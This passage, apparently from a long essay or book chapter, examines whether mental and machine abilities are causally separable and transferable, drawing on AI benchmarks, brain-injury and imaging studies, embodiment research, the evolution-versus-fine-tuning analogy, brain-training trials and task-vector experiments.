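Someone who only wants a machine that can do many things doesn't need to know how its abilities are organised. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define a system's generality as its expected score on a task drawn from the whole range of tasks that matter. They argue that measuring this doesn't require assuming any underlying intelligence. They add that an average isn't enough by itself, since two systems may have the same average when one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. By their definition, a system could be general because it had one very flexible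 ability or thousands of separate ones.

### Predictions that gains won't carry over

If abilities are separate enough, improving one should leave the others roughly where they were. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) makes a similar claim about 23 proposed requirements for general intelligence, including connecting symbols to things in the world, reasoning about causes, having a body, taking part in institutions and dealing with other agents' incentives. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, argues that these requirements belong to different levels of description, from computing to law and economics, and that none reduces to another, so progress on one wouldn't by itself be progress on the rest. The paper draws five predictions from this argument and gives a result that would count against each.

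| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Better connection of symbols to the world won't carry over to causal reasoning | A correlation above 0.7 between the two, across at least ten leading families of models in the same year |
| Skill at passing on culture and skill at taking part in institutions will vary together more than either does with causal reasoning | Causal reasoning correlates just as strongly with passing on culture |
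| No single advance will bring proportional gains in both bodily tasks and formal reasoning within one generation of models | One release improves on both by similar amounts, with the same weights and no special fine-tuning |
| Systems trained so that honesty and cooperation pay will coordinate better than comparable systems | Such training brings no measurable gain |
| No single innovation will bring gains on several requirements at once | One innovation brings significant gains on at least three requirements at two or more levels |

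Shared causes are a problem for the first two predictions. Bakshi recognises this and asks researchers to compare whole families of models instead of individual versions, but families also differ in size and data. Among Krakauer's models, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71 even with the trend over time removed, just above Bakshi's limit. If causal reasoning and the connection of symbols to the world correlated that strongly, the first prediction would fail, even if nobody had shown that gains in one produced gains in the other. The predictions about single advances are better tests because they concern what happens when developers change something, though a new model usually differs from the previous one in many ways.

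The reasoning behind the predictions also has a gap. Bakshi takes the idea of irreducible levels from a 1974 paper by Jerry Fodor, who argued that the things sciences such as economics study can take indefinitely many physical forms. Money can be coins, paper or entries in a computer, so no single physical description covers all of it. But a physical event such as a fire at a bank can still have economic effects. Similarly, two requirements might need quite different explanations even though improving one improves the other.

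Bakshi's main example comes from a series of abstract puzzle tests. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, followed in March 2025. Reasoning models that had done well on the first test scored at most about 20% on it, and the best entry in that year's competition reached about 24%. Bakshi presents this as a small-scale example of gains on one test failing to carry over to another.

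Low scores soon after a harder test appears don't show whether the setback will last. The example is a poor test of Bakshi's thesis, because ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 both pose abstract puzzles, while the thesis is about requirements as different as causal reasoning and taking part in institutions. Bakshi also cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, who found that gains from a form of further training often vanished outside the subjects the training covered. That is a better kind of evidence, because it concerns how training changes a model.

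## What brain injury, brain imaging and bodily loss show

Brain injuries give more direct evidence than test scores about whether abilities are causally separable, because each injury changes a single person. In a *dissociation*, damage impairs one ability but leaves another largely intact. For example, after a stroke a doctor might no longer recognise faces but still remember drug doses.

A single case like hers may only show that recognising faces is harder than remembering doses. Suppose both tasks draw on a shared resource, with faces taking 80 units and doses taking 50. An injury that leaves her 60 units will stop her recognising faces, but she will still remember doses. No injury to that resource could do the reverse. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a *double dissociation*, which adds a second patient with the opposite pattern. They have usually inferred from such a pair that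 separate modules do the two jobs in a healthy mind, but that inference is less secure than it looks.

The best-known patient in this literature is Henry Molaison, whom scientists called H.M. until he died in 2008. In 1953, the surgeon William Scoville treated his severe epilepsy by removing tissue from the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards H.M. could hardly form new memories of facts or events, but he could still repeat back a short string of digits. His IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 when Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described him in 1957. Milner later had him trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer errors over three days of practice, though he didn't remember having practised. In 1970, Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described K.F., a man with the opposite problem. He could reliably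 repeat only one or two spoken items, but his long-term learning was normal.

So "recall", one item on the list of the doctor's abilities, covers several abilities that injury can separate. But H.M.'s case also lends some support to the whole-organism objection. A doctor with his injury might still know her pharmacology and reason well about the patient in front of her, but she would forget him soon after leaving the room. She would be unable to practise medicine even though she had kept most of her abilities.

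### Arithmetic and causal reasoning without grammar

*Aphasia* is the loss of language through brain damage. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with severe aphasia after large injuries to the left side of the brain. All three could match most single words to pictures, but none could construct a new clause. The researchers gave them sentences and sums with similar demands. A listener has to use word order to pick the right picture for "The man killed the lion", just as someone calculating 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 has to use the order of the numbers.

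| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences with reversible roles (out of 100, guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Subtractions in both orders (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Divisions in both orders (out of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Sums whose brackets change the answer (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The three men found brackets harder, but they clearly understood what brackets do. Working through 36 ÷ (3 × 2) from left to right gives 24 instead of 6, and they made only seven such mistakes in 192 attempts. They could also keep applying a rule to its own result. When asked to keep finding a larger number below the limit, S.O., a former university professor with advanced training in mathematics, produced 2.9, 2.99, 2.995, 2.997 and so on.

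The men's scores don't settle how arithmetic and grammar are related in the brain. Varley and colleagues offer two explanations. The adult mind may have separate mechanisms for grammar and mathematical structure, or it may have a single mechanism for both, which the injuries cut off from words but not from digits. Either would produce the same scores, but an engineer copying the men's arithmetic would need to know which is true, because in the second case she would be copying part of what grammar normally uses.

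Causal reasoning can survive too. *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness* cites cases of people with aphasia who had lost grammar but could still work out causes from pictures. It also reports a brain-imaging experiment in which healthy people read pairs of sentences, and their language areas were more active when the pairs were not causally connected, perhaps because these were harder to make sense of. According to *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning*, another patient, PH, did almost perfectly on tests of what someone with a false belief would think, although he had lost the kinds of sentence that children seem to need to pass such tests.

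Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review many such cases and also describe the opposite pattern. Some people with brain damage reason badly but seem to have full command of language, and people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, often have an intellectual disability but nearly typical language. They conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for any kind of thought researchers have tested so far.

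Critics question the choice of patients. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* points out that many "severe" patients have lost grammar but still understand single words, and may still talk to themselves silently. People with deeper losses, who can't produce meaningful language or match simple words to pictures, do worse at reasoning. That is a fair objection to the general claim, but it doesn't explain S.A.'s arithmetic. He matched spoken numbers between 20 and 100 to the right digits only 46% of the time, yet he got 19 out of 20 additions and 19 out of 20 multiplications right, so he is very unlikely to have done them in silent number words.

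The more severe losses are also hard to interpret, because a stroke large enough to destroy language often destroys nearby brain tissue that supports other abilities. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* describes a study by van Mourik and colleagues of 17 people with global aphasia, which affects both speaking and understanding. Some had almost normal scores on non-verbal tests and others were severely impaired, but their scores were unrelated to how much speech they understood. The people who could still reason are more informative than those who couldn't, because there shouldn't be any such people if reasoning needed language.

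In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull replies to Fedorenko and her colleagues that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself. This could be true of some thoughts but not of sums. A more serious limitation is that Varley's patients learned arithmetic before their injuries, when they still had language. Varley and colleagues accept that grammar or number words may help children learn mathematics. Deaf children whose families don't sign provide some evidence about this, since they may spend years with little access to language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that this lack of access harms many aspects of cognition and delays some kinds of reasoning, but people who grow up this way can still learn mathematics and reason about chains of causes.

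Brain damage can impair one part of arithmetic and spare another. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes a patient who was very bad at recalling number facts but excellent at deriving them, as someone might get 6 × 7 by adding 6 to 6 × 6. Other patients have lost procedures but kept facts. Mental arithmetic therefore consists of at least two or three abilities, although it seemed a good example of a single narrow one, and studies of other patients might divide it further.

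### Damage that lowers many scores at once

Other injuries have much broader effects. Some reduce *fluid intelligence*, called fluid reasoning in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which predicts success at a wide range of tasks. Psychologists test it with puzzles such as choosing the missing shape in a pattern. In *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010) studied 80 people with brain injuries and found that loss of fluid intelligence was linked to damage in particular regions of the frontal and parietal lobes. These regions belong to the *multiple-demand network*, named for its activity during many kinds of difficult tasks.

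Parts of this network lie right beside language areas, so damage to those areas might have caused the harm. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues tested this in the same 80 patients in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*. They used scans of healthy people to estimate how much of each injury fell within each network, and compared each patient's puzzle scores with an estimate of their scores before the injury. Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network tended to have lost more (a correlation of −0.30), while damage to the language network was almost unrelated to the loss (0.04). Language network damage did predict how few words patients could produce in a minute, once the researchers had allowed for fluid intelligence. A correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the differences between patients, so it predicts little about any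 one of them. The study also excluded people with obvious aphasia, which leaves out the most severe damage to language.

Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, came to a different conclusion with 227 patients and 165 healthy people. Only patients with frontal injuries did worse on a pattern test, especially if the injury was on the right, and it made no difference whether the injury touched the multiple-demand network. But of the 176 patients with usable scans, 153 had injuries that touched it, which left only 23 for comparison. The study also measured involvement as the share of an injury that lay inside the network, so an injury of 2 cubic centimetres entirely inside it scores 100%, while one of 40 cubic centimetres that is half inside scores 50%, although it destroys ten times as much of the network. Woolgar's team measured volume,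 which seems the better guide to how much of the network a patient has lost. Even so, the right frontal lobe may matter more than Woolgar's team thought.

Some parts of the brain contribute to a great many tasks. Research summarised in *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* found that the loss of fluid intelligence fully explained why patients with frontal damage did badly at sorting cards by a changing rule, producing words, and joining numbers and letters in alternating order. It didn't explain why they had trouble handling several tasks at once, so even very broad damage doesn't affect all abilities in the same way.

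Major damage to the frontal lobes can cause *goal neglect*, in which a person understands a rule but breaks it anyway. A doctor with this problem could say she should check on a patient again in an hour, and then not go. Patients can lose grammar and keep their fluid intelligence, but someone who loses much of her fluid intelligence will do worse at many other things. This suggests that cognition isn't a list of equal, independent abilities. Fluid intelligence is more like consumption in Herbert Simon's economy, which doesn't fit inside any one block.

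### What damage can reveal about parts

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how far a scientist can work backwards from damage to the parts of a system, using a machine whose parts engineers already understood. They took an exact simulation of the processor in an early Atari games console, disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked whether each of three games would still start. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and losing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. The other 385 mattered to some games and not others, including some whose loss stopped only *Donkey Kong* or only *Space Invaders*.

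A transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needs, out of the three games, does something much simpler than run the game, such as helping to add two binary digits, though a neuropsychologist might be tempted to call it the Donkey Kong transistor. A fourth game might need it too. The dissociation is real, because removing the transistor stops one game and leaves the others working. But the transistor did not contain the game, and moving it to another machine would not make *Donkey Kong* run there.

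Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from damaging the processor if it had been repeating a single operation, and that removing something larger, such as the whole graphics chip, might have roughly separated its functions. Varley's tests come closer to testing single operations than the three video games do, because they compare particular operations in language with similar ones in arithmetic. But brains raise a problem that the chip did not, because undamaged regions can take over some of the work of damaged ones.

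Some people with brain damage read concrete words such as "table" much better than abstract words such as "truth", and a few show the reverse. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, produced both patterns in a neural network without the separate modules for concrete and abstract words that these patterns might suggest. The network converted the letters of a word into its meaning and then its sound. Damage to the connections coming from the letters mostly impaired the reading of abstract words, whereas damage to a set of connections that tidied up the meanings mostly impaired the reading of concrete ones. The two sets handled different stages of processing, and every word went through both. Random damage within either set could also produce the opposite pattern.

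Some modellers dispute how far this generalises, because a network in which every unit contributes equally to everything doesn't seem to produce genuine double dissociations. Parts of Plaut's network did have different functions, but these didn't match the division between the two lists of words. *Commentary on Thomas* similarly argues that the usual inference starts from categories the experimenter chose and assumes that the mind has a module for each.

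Double dissociations can also arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism whose performance after damage varied along a bell curve, with apparent dissociations in both tails. Suppose researchers damage 1,000 copies of such a network at random and compare each copy's scores on two tasks. In about six copies, the first score will exceed the second by at least 2.5 standard deviations more than average, and about six others will show an equally extreme difference in favor of the second task. If journals published only those twelve cases, the network would seem to have two modules.

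These results undermine the inference from a double dissociation to a pair of modules, but they weaken a more modest inference much less. If S.A. can subtract but does no better than guessing at sentence structure, then subtraction in an adult doesn't need a working grasp of sentence structure. One well-tested patient is enough to show this, however rare his case is and however a modeller explains it. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater likewise doubts that double dissociations can reveal modules in general, but thinks that even a single dissociation can count against a whole class of theories if none of them can reproduce it.

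### One brain region, many tasks

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which tend to follow the activity of nerve cells. It lets researchers study healthy people, but it shows which regions are active during a task, not which ones the task needs. For example, *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the language network was active in healthy people during a task about events in pictures. But S.A. and P.R., two of Varley's three patients, could do the task despite having lost most of that network, which is evidence that the task can be done without it.

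The philosopher and cognitive scientist Michael Anderson used imaging to argue for *neural reuse*, the theory that the brain uses the same circuits for many different purposes. In a 2010 review, he reported on 1,469 fMRI experiments in eleven domains, including vision, language, reasoning and emotion. A typical region of the cortex was active in tasks from nine of the eleven. He suggested that evolution and learning mostly produce new abilities by combining old circuits in new ways. On this theory, the doctor's skill at diagnosis would come from combining, in a particular way, regions that she also uses for walking or recognising her friends.

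Activity in a brain region may reveal little about what a person is doing. In 2006, the psychologist Russell Poldrack searched a database of imaging results for activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe. He found it in 166 of 869 comparisons involving language (19%) and 199 of 2,353 comparisons that didn't involve language (8.5%). If a scientist starts by thinking there's a 50% chance that someone is using language, activity in Broca's area should raise her estimate only to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.085), or about 69%.

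Some researchers think the trouble lies in the categories. In *After Phrenology* (2014), Anderson proposed that scientists describe each brain region by its whole profile of activity across tasks instead of assigning it a function such as "language". In 2022, Luiz Pessoa, Loreta Medina and Ester Desfilis argued that neuroscientists should stop organising their field around terms such as attention, memory and emotion, and study complex behaviour instead. H.M.'s case is another reason to distrust the everyday word "memory". If these critics are right, the familiar list of mental abilities may be a poor guide to what an engineer could copy separately. A better list might still exist, but its items might not have names yet.

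Part of the apparent overlap arises because most of the experiments in such reviews average over many people. Woolgar and colleagues note that language regions and multiple-demand regions lie side by side in the frontal lobe, and that their exact positions vary from person to person. Averaging can therefore make two neighbouring regions look like one that does everything. Fedorenko and colleagues report that when researchers locate the language network in each person separately, it shows little activity during arithmetic, logic, reading computer code and thinking about other people's beliefs.

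That answer works better for language than for the multiple-demand network, which does serve many tasks. Its defenders can say that a region may do different things by being active in different patterns. Suppose a region has two groups of cells, A and B. One task produces activity of 3 in A and 1 in B, and another produces 1 in A and 3 in B. The average is 2 both times, so the region looks equally involved, but measuring the groups separately would show which task is under way. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* reports that cells in corresponding regions of the monkey brain change what they respond to as each step of a task requires.

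Separate patterns don't guarantee separable abilities, though. Destroying either group of cells would affect both tasks, as with the two adjustable numbers u and v. The reply shows that abilities can be distinct even if they share brain regions. Removing only one ability would mean changing the pattern for one task while sparing the other, and surgery and strokes are far too imprecise to do that.

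### Losing the use of the body

The argument that thinking depends on a living body can also be checked against evidence from people who have lost most of the use of theirs. In *locked-in syndrome*, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, a person is awake but can move little except the eyes. Caroline Schnakers and her colleagues tested ten such people in a 2008 study, *Cognitive function in the locked-in syndrome*, using questions they could answer with eye movements. Those whose damage was limited to the brainstem did about as well as healthy people who also had to answer with their eyes. The patients with clear deficits also had damage elsewhere in the brain.

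A severe injury to the spinal cord in the neck takes away feeling as well as movement. In a 2017 study of 150 adults with spinal cord injuries at various levels, Ashley Craig and colleagues found signs of cognitive impairment in nearly three in ten, far more than among people without such injuries. A fall or crash that damages the spine often injures the brain too, and pain, medication, poor sleep and depression can all lower test scores, so this isn't clear evidence that cognition needs a working body. The other seven in ten had no impairment, which is harder to explain if reasoning needs continuous signals between the brain and the limbs.

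All these people had used their bodies normally for years, so people born without part of the usual body are better evidence about development. One theory says that we understand other people's actions by silently simulating them with our own motor system. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five people born with absent or severely shortened arms. Across eight experiments, the five recognised, predicted and remembered hand and arm movements about as well as people with typical arms. The group was small and varied, but the theory seems to predict that all of them would have difficulty.

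Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people. Participants sorted animals by shape, skin texture and colour, and ranked them by size. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed, except about colour. Colour is what sighted people find easiest to put into words, which suggests that the blind participants had not simply memorised what others told them. The researchers think they inferred much of the rest from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. So people can know a good deal about how things look without having seen them, though some of this knowledge apparently requires sight, or is at least much harder to infer.

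In these cases, reasoning and concepts mostly don't seem to depend on a particular limb or sense, or on being able to move now. That counts against strong versions of Mitchell's suggestion that abstract concepts rest on bodily experience, if the experience has to be of one specific kind. It doesn't count against Evan Thompson's claim that things matter only to a being that has to keep itself alive, because a locked-in patient still gets hungry, breathes and has a heart that speeds up when she is frightened. People born without arms or sight grew up reaching for things with their feet or exploring them by hand, and other people looked after them and talked to them. No human has ever learned anything without a living body, so studies of human patients can't show what a learner without one would lack.

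## The analogy between human learning and fine-tuning

The fine-tuning analogy is a proposed likeness between how neural networks learn and how people learn, and it has two versions. In the *evolutionary version*, natural selection did for our species what broad training does for a base model, and a person's education is the fine-tuning. A doctor's skill at diagnosis is then a small addition to abilities she shares with nearly everyone. In the *written-record version*, the learner is a machine, which picks up some human abilities by training on the huge record people have left of what they know and how they reason. A person can accept either version without the other, because the first describes how a person's abilities fit together and the second describes how an ability might pass from people to a machine.

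### Evolution as broad training

The evolutionary version matches up the two kinds of learner like this:

| | Neural network | Human being |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad training** | Gradient descent on a vast collection of text | Natural selection over many generations |
| **What stores the result** | The base model's weights | The genome |
| **What the next learner gets** | A copy of all the weights | A genome, from which a brain has to grow |
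| **Fine-tuning** | More gradient descent on a smaller set of examples | Upbringing, schooling and practice |

Much of the analogy's appeal comes from animals that can do things they have had no time to learn. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, points out that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, and that evolution, like training, extracts regularities from the world. Training a network on examples labelled with the right answers is called supervised learning, but Zador thinks "supervised evolution" would be "just as accurate (or inaccurate)" a name.

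The comparison might also explain why children need so little data. In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer imagines an unbroken line of parents and children, each taking in 20,000 words a day. At that rate, a single child needs nearly fourteen years to take in 100 million words, while the whole line takes in 730 billion over 100,000 years. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

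But the child never heard those 730 billion words. Pope stresses in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that what a generation of animals has learned is lost when it dies. An ancestor who heard hundreds of millions of words influenced her descendants' genomes only through how many children she had and which of them survived. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a network's weights after every batch of text.

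The genome is also far too small to store the wiring of a trained brain. Zador estimates that a human brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes about 37 bits (log₂ 10^11), so a complete wiring diagram would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The genome has about three billion letters, each holding at most two bits, for a total of 6 × 10^9 bits, about 600,000 times too few. The genome must therefore encode rules for growing a brain, whereas engineers who reuse a network usually copy most or all of its weights.

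The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this problem with Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, in an October 2025 interview published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy called pretraining (the usual name for broad training) "crappy evolution", meaning a practical way to reach a starting point with a lot already built in. Patel objected that evolution supplies a method for finding knowledge, not the knowledge itself. Karpathy, who had already said he was very careful about comparing networks with animals, largely agreed. He added that pretraining does two separate things: it fills a network with facts, and it gives the network general procedures for solving problems. He would like to remove many of the facts and keep a "cognitive core". That plan assumes that knowledge and problem-solving are causally separable in a network. The doctor's recall already involved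 a good deal of inference, which is a reason not to take this assumption for granted.

A small genome can still pass on particular abilities. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) describes compressing a network's weights into a much smaller artificial "genome". The network decoded from it performed well before any further training, much as a spider builds webs without being taught. Zador suspects that such heavy compression favours general rules over specific ones, and he notes that the brain areas for sight and hearing have similar wiring. If so, evolution gives each child something between a finished base model and an untrained one.

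In Grimmer's mathematical model, evolution is a search for good ways to learn. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, whereas evolution adjusts the starting weights and the learning rule. Grimmer assumes that any failure in childhood may be fatal, and measures a child's performance at each stage by L, the logarithm of the chance of surviving it. Evolution then favours whatever maximises the sum of L over childhood. Suppose one kind of child has a 90% chance of surviving each of three stages, while another starts out worse and has chances of 60%, 95% and 99%. About 73% of the first kind grow up, but only 56% of the second, although the second kind ends up more capable. So evolution doesn't simply select for the best adult, whereas engineers usually care only about how well a network performs after training.

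In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes rejects the evolutionary version of the analogy. He likens evolution to the engineers who write the code to train a network, the genome to that code, learning within a lifetime to the training, and an adult's thinking to what the trained network does. Byrnes was predicting how people would build artificial general intelligence, but his comparison also applies to education. If he is right, the doctor was not born with a finished model for her schooling to adjust.

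Newborn babies fit his picture better. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, asks where evolution's head start is, given that a human baby can't crawl for its first 5,000 hours. A base model, by contrast, can already continue a story or a legal contract before fine-tuning.

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, accepts the comparison between evolution and broad training but extends it to fine-tuning. He compares human learning to *in-context learning*, in which a network picks up a task from examples or instructions in its prompt while its weights stay the same. He argues that people can learn a skill from an explanation or a handful of examples, whereas fine-tuning needs many examples. Fine-tuning on one skill can also suddenly ruin another, while human skills fade gradually.

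These differences are real, but in-context learning leaves out most of what an education does. Karpathy compares the prompt to working memory, and the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. The doctor uses both kinds of memory when she keeps tonight's patient in mind and draws on lectures from years before. A network that learns only from its prompt loses what it learned once the prompt is gone, unless something else saves it. It is closer to H.M., who could repeat a string of digits but couldn't remember having practised a task, than to a medical student. Human learning can be fast and lasting at once, so in-context learning is the better comparison for its speed and fine-tuning for the lasting change.

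The doctor could already read, reason and talk to people when she entered medical school. Her medical training added to this broad base, whether that base came mostly from her genes or her childhood, so her case doesn't depend on settling this dispute.

### What practice on one task does for others

If practice makes a small addition to a broad base, it should improve the practised task and leave most others unchanged. In 1901, the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise judging the areas of rectangles and found that this helped much less with other shapes and sizes. They proposed that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements.

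Owen, Hampshire and colleagues tried this in *Putting brain training to the test* (2010), using computer exercises that were supposed to improve general mental ability. For six weeks, one group of volunteers practised reasoning, planning and problem-solving online. Another practised short-term memory, attention, mathematics and visuospatial tasks, while a control group looked up answers to obscure questions. Before and after the six weeks, everyone took four tests that were not part of the training, covering reasoning, verbal short-term memory, spatial working memory and learning pairs of items.

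With 11,430 people in the analysis, even a trivial gain could be statistically significant, so the researchers reported *effect sizes*, which express a gain as a fraction of the spread (the standard deviation) of people's scores. Alzforum's *Brain Training Falls Short in Big Online Experiment* gives effect sizes of 0.73 and above for the practised tasks. The Hospitalist's *Brain Exercises Fail to Increase Cognitive Power* gives effect sizes of 0.01 to 0.22 for the four other tests. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.73 moves an average person above 77% of the original scores, a gain of 0.22 moves them above 59%, and a gain of 0.01 barely changes their position.

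Many of the volunteers may not have trained very hard. Most of the 52,617 who signed up dropped out, and the analysis included anyone who had finished at least two sessions and both rounds of tests. *Online games training aging brains* (2012) criticises the trial on these grounds, and its own experiment found modest gains in one kind of reasoning after people played training games. But longer practice doesn't reliably help. In *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* (2025), 103 healthy older adults spent three months on either a brain-training app or a comparison activity. The app users improved at its exercises but gained no more than the comparison group on anything else.

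Working memory seemed the most likely exception, because so many tasks use it. An early study suggested that training it could raise fluid intelligence, but *Commercial Brain Training* (2021) reports that later studies failed to reproduce the effect. In a 2017 trial, *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, people did better on several intelligence tests after six weeks of training, but so did people who had practised something else and people who had practised nothing. All three groups probably improved because they had taken the tests once before. The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have pooled the results of many such trials in a series of meta-analyses. They find that practice helps with similar tasks, but that the benefit to dissimilar ones shrinks to almost nothing when the control group also has something engaging to do.

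These results fit the idea that training makes small additions, but they are weaker evidence for separable abilities than they seem. People gained skill at one task while their other scores stayed much the same, so that skill meets the definition of causal separability. But the skill may have been specific to one game. If someone practises a memory game for six weeks and does no better on other memory tests, her general memory hasn't improved, so the trial can't show how improving it would affect her reasoning.

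The results also don't show that the new skill could exist without the rest. In the earlier example, a doctor's scores for recall and for reading faces both depended partly on something like alertness. Practice might improve only the part specific to recall, but losing alertness would still lower both scores. The same asymmetry could explain why losing fluid intelligence harms so many abilities, even though no one has found an exercise that improves them all.

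Six weeks of puzzles are also a poor model of an education. A child who learns to read can then learn from textbooks, and according to mutualism, abilities help each other grow over the years of childhood. The brain-training trials were too short, and their participants too old, to test that claim.

### Using a concept and working one out

In the written-record version, a network trains on what doctors and other people have written, so nobody has to extract anything directly from the doctor's mind. Karpathy thinks today's systems are more like "ghosts" than animals because they come from imitating people's documents and not from evolution.

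Training on records can teach things that the records don't state. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) discusses a network that Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network's internal activity contained information about the positions of the pieces on the board, and when the researchers altered that activity, its predictions of legal moves changed. In the same way, a network trained on case reports might learn a way of reasoning that none of the reports explains.

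Wu's main point is that using a concept other people worked out is different from being able to work it out. Two systems could have the same accurate map of six places and the same method for finding routes. Both could find the shortest way between any two places, including routes the mapmaker never thought of. But if the same places were connected differently, and both systems received reports on all 15 possible connections, one might draw a new map from the reports while the other had no means of doing so and kept the old one. No question about the old map, however hard, could have revealed this difference.

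Learning from a description is also a different ability from learning from examples. In another of Wu's cases, devices have four features that can each be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations. One of six possible rules decides which devices belong to a category. Six well-chosen examples are enough to identify the rule, which then classifies the other ten combinations. But a system that can follow any of the six rules once it is stated may be unable to tell which rule fits the examples. Even a system that can do this may be bad at choosing examples. If it is allowed 16 questions and asks about the same device every time, it learns nothing from the repeats.

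Wu draws five distinctions of this kind. Here they are with examples from medicine:

| What a system has shown it can do | What it may still be unable to do |
|---|---|
| Recognise a disease in patients who look quite different | Learn to tell a new disease apart from fresh cases |
| Apply a diagnostic rule to patients it has never seen | Work out the rule |
| Learn a new rule from a written guideline | Find the rule in a set of cases |
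| Find a rule in cases that someone has chosen | Decide which cases or tests to look at |
| Remember a rule from one patient to the next | Build up knowledge over years |

The argument shows only that the abilities on the left don't guarantee those on the right. Experiments have to determine whether an actual network has both, and the answer can depend on what counts as the system. Wu describes a small network that learned to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. It trained on 30% of the possible sums and then got others right, using a procedure that nobody had given it. Training produced that procedure, but this doesn't show that the finished network could find another one from a few examples. Some systems for solving abstract puzzles do infer new rules from examples. In these systems, a model proposes small programs, which are then checked against the examples. Wu credits the whole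 system for this ability, not the model alone.

Most doctors didn't work out the rules they use either. They learned them from teachers and books, and Wu says this is no reason to deny that doctors understand the rules. The distinction therefore doesn't separate people from machines. It matters more for whether machines can surpass people or only match them. A machine that could only use concepts it was given might diagnose known diseases as well as any doctor, or better, but it couldn't discover new ones.

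### What an addition needs from its base

Both versions of the analogy are weak arguments for portability, mainly because a fine-tuned addition doesn't work without its base. The one-weight network described earlier had a weight of 0.5, and the right answer for an input of 2 was 3. Training it fully would raise the weight to 1.5, so the addition is 1. On its own, a weight of 1 gives an answer of 2. Added to another network whose weight is 2, it gives an answer of 6. The addition works only in a network whose weight is close to 0.5 beforehand. Researchers can measure how close two real networks with billions of weights have to be by moving additions between them.

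A brain and a language model don't have matching weights, so an engineer couldn't copy what medical training added to a doctor's brain into a model. Her medical knowledge can be small compared with everything else she knows only because it relies on the rest. One sentence is enough to teach her that a pill can cause bleeding, because she already knows what pills and blood are and why losing blood is dangerous. A smaller addition requires the system that receives it to supply more of this background knowledge.

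To learn from a record, a learner has to be able to make sense of it, and language models can do that with most writing. They don't need matching weights, just as a student doesn't need a copy of her teacher's brain. But they bring different background knowledge and experience to the record than human readers do. This matters because every record leaves things out, including textbooks and the data on people's choices in psychology experiments that researchers used to train a model called Centaur. A textbook can describe how to find a vein in a few lines because its readers have hands and have felt veins under their own skin. It doesn't need to explain why a patient's fear matters, because its readers have been frightened themselves.

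## Experiments that move abilities between neural networks

Researchers can try to take an ability out of one neural network and put it into another, because they can copy, change and restore every weight. They can then check what else changed, and whether the same change works in a different network. Nobody can do the same with people, such as by moving a doctor's skill at diagnosis into a colleague and then testing them both.

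### Adding and subtracting skills

The simplest method treats a skill as whatever fine-tuning did to the weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called this difference a *task vector*. If θ_base is the list of weights in the base model and θ_tuned is the list after fine-tuning on a task, the task vector is

τ = θ_tuned − θ_base.

To apply it to a network with weights θ, a researcher multiplies it by some number λ and adds the result:

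θ_new = θ + λτ.

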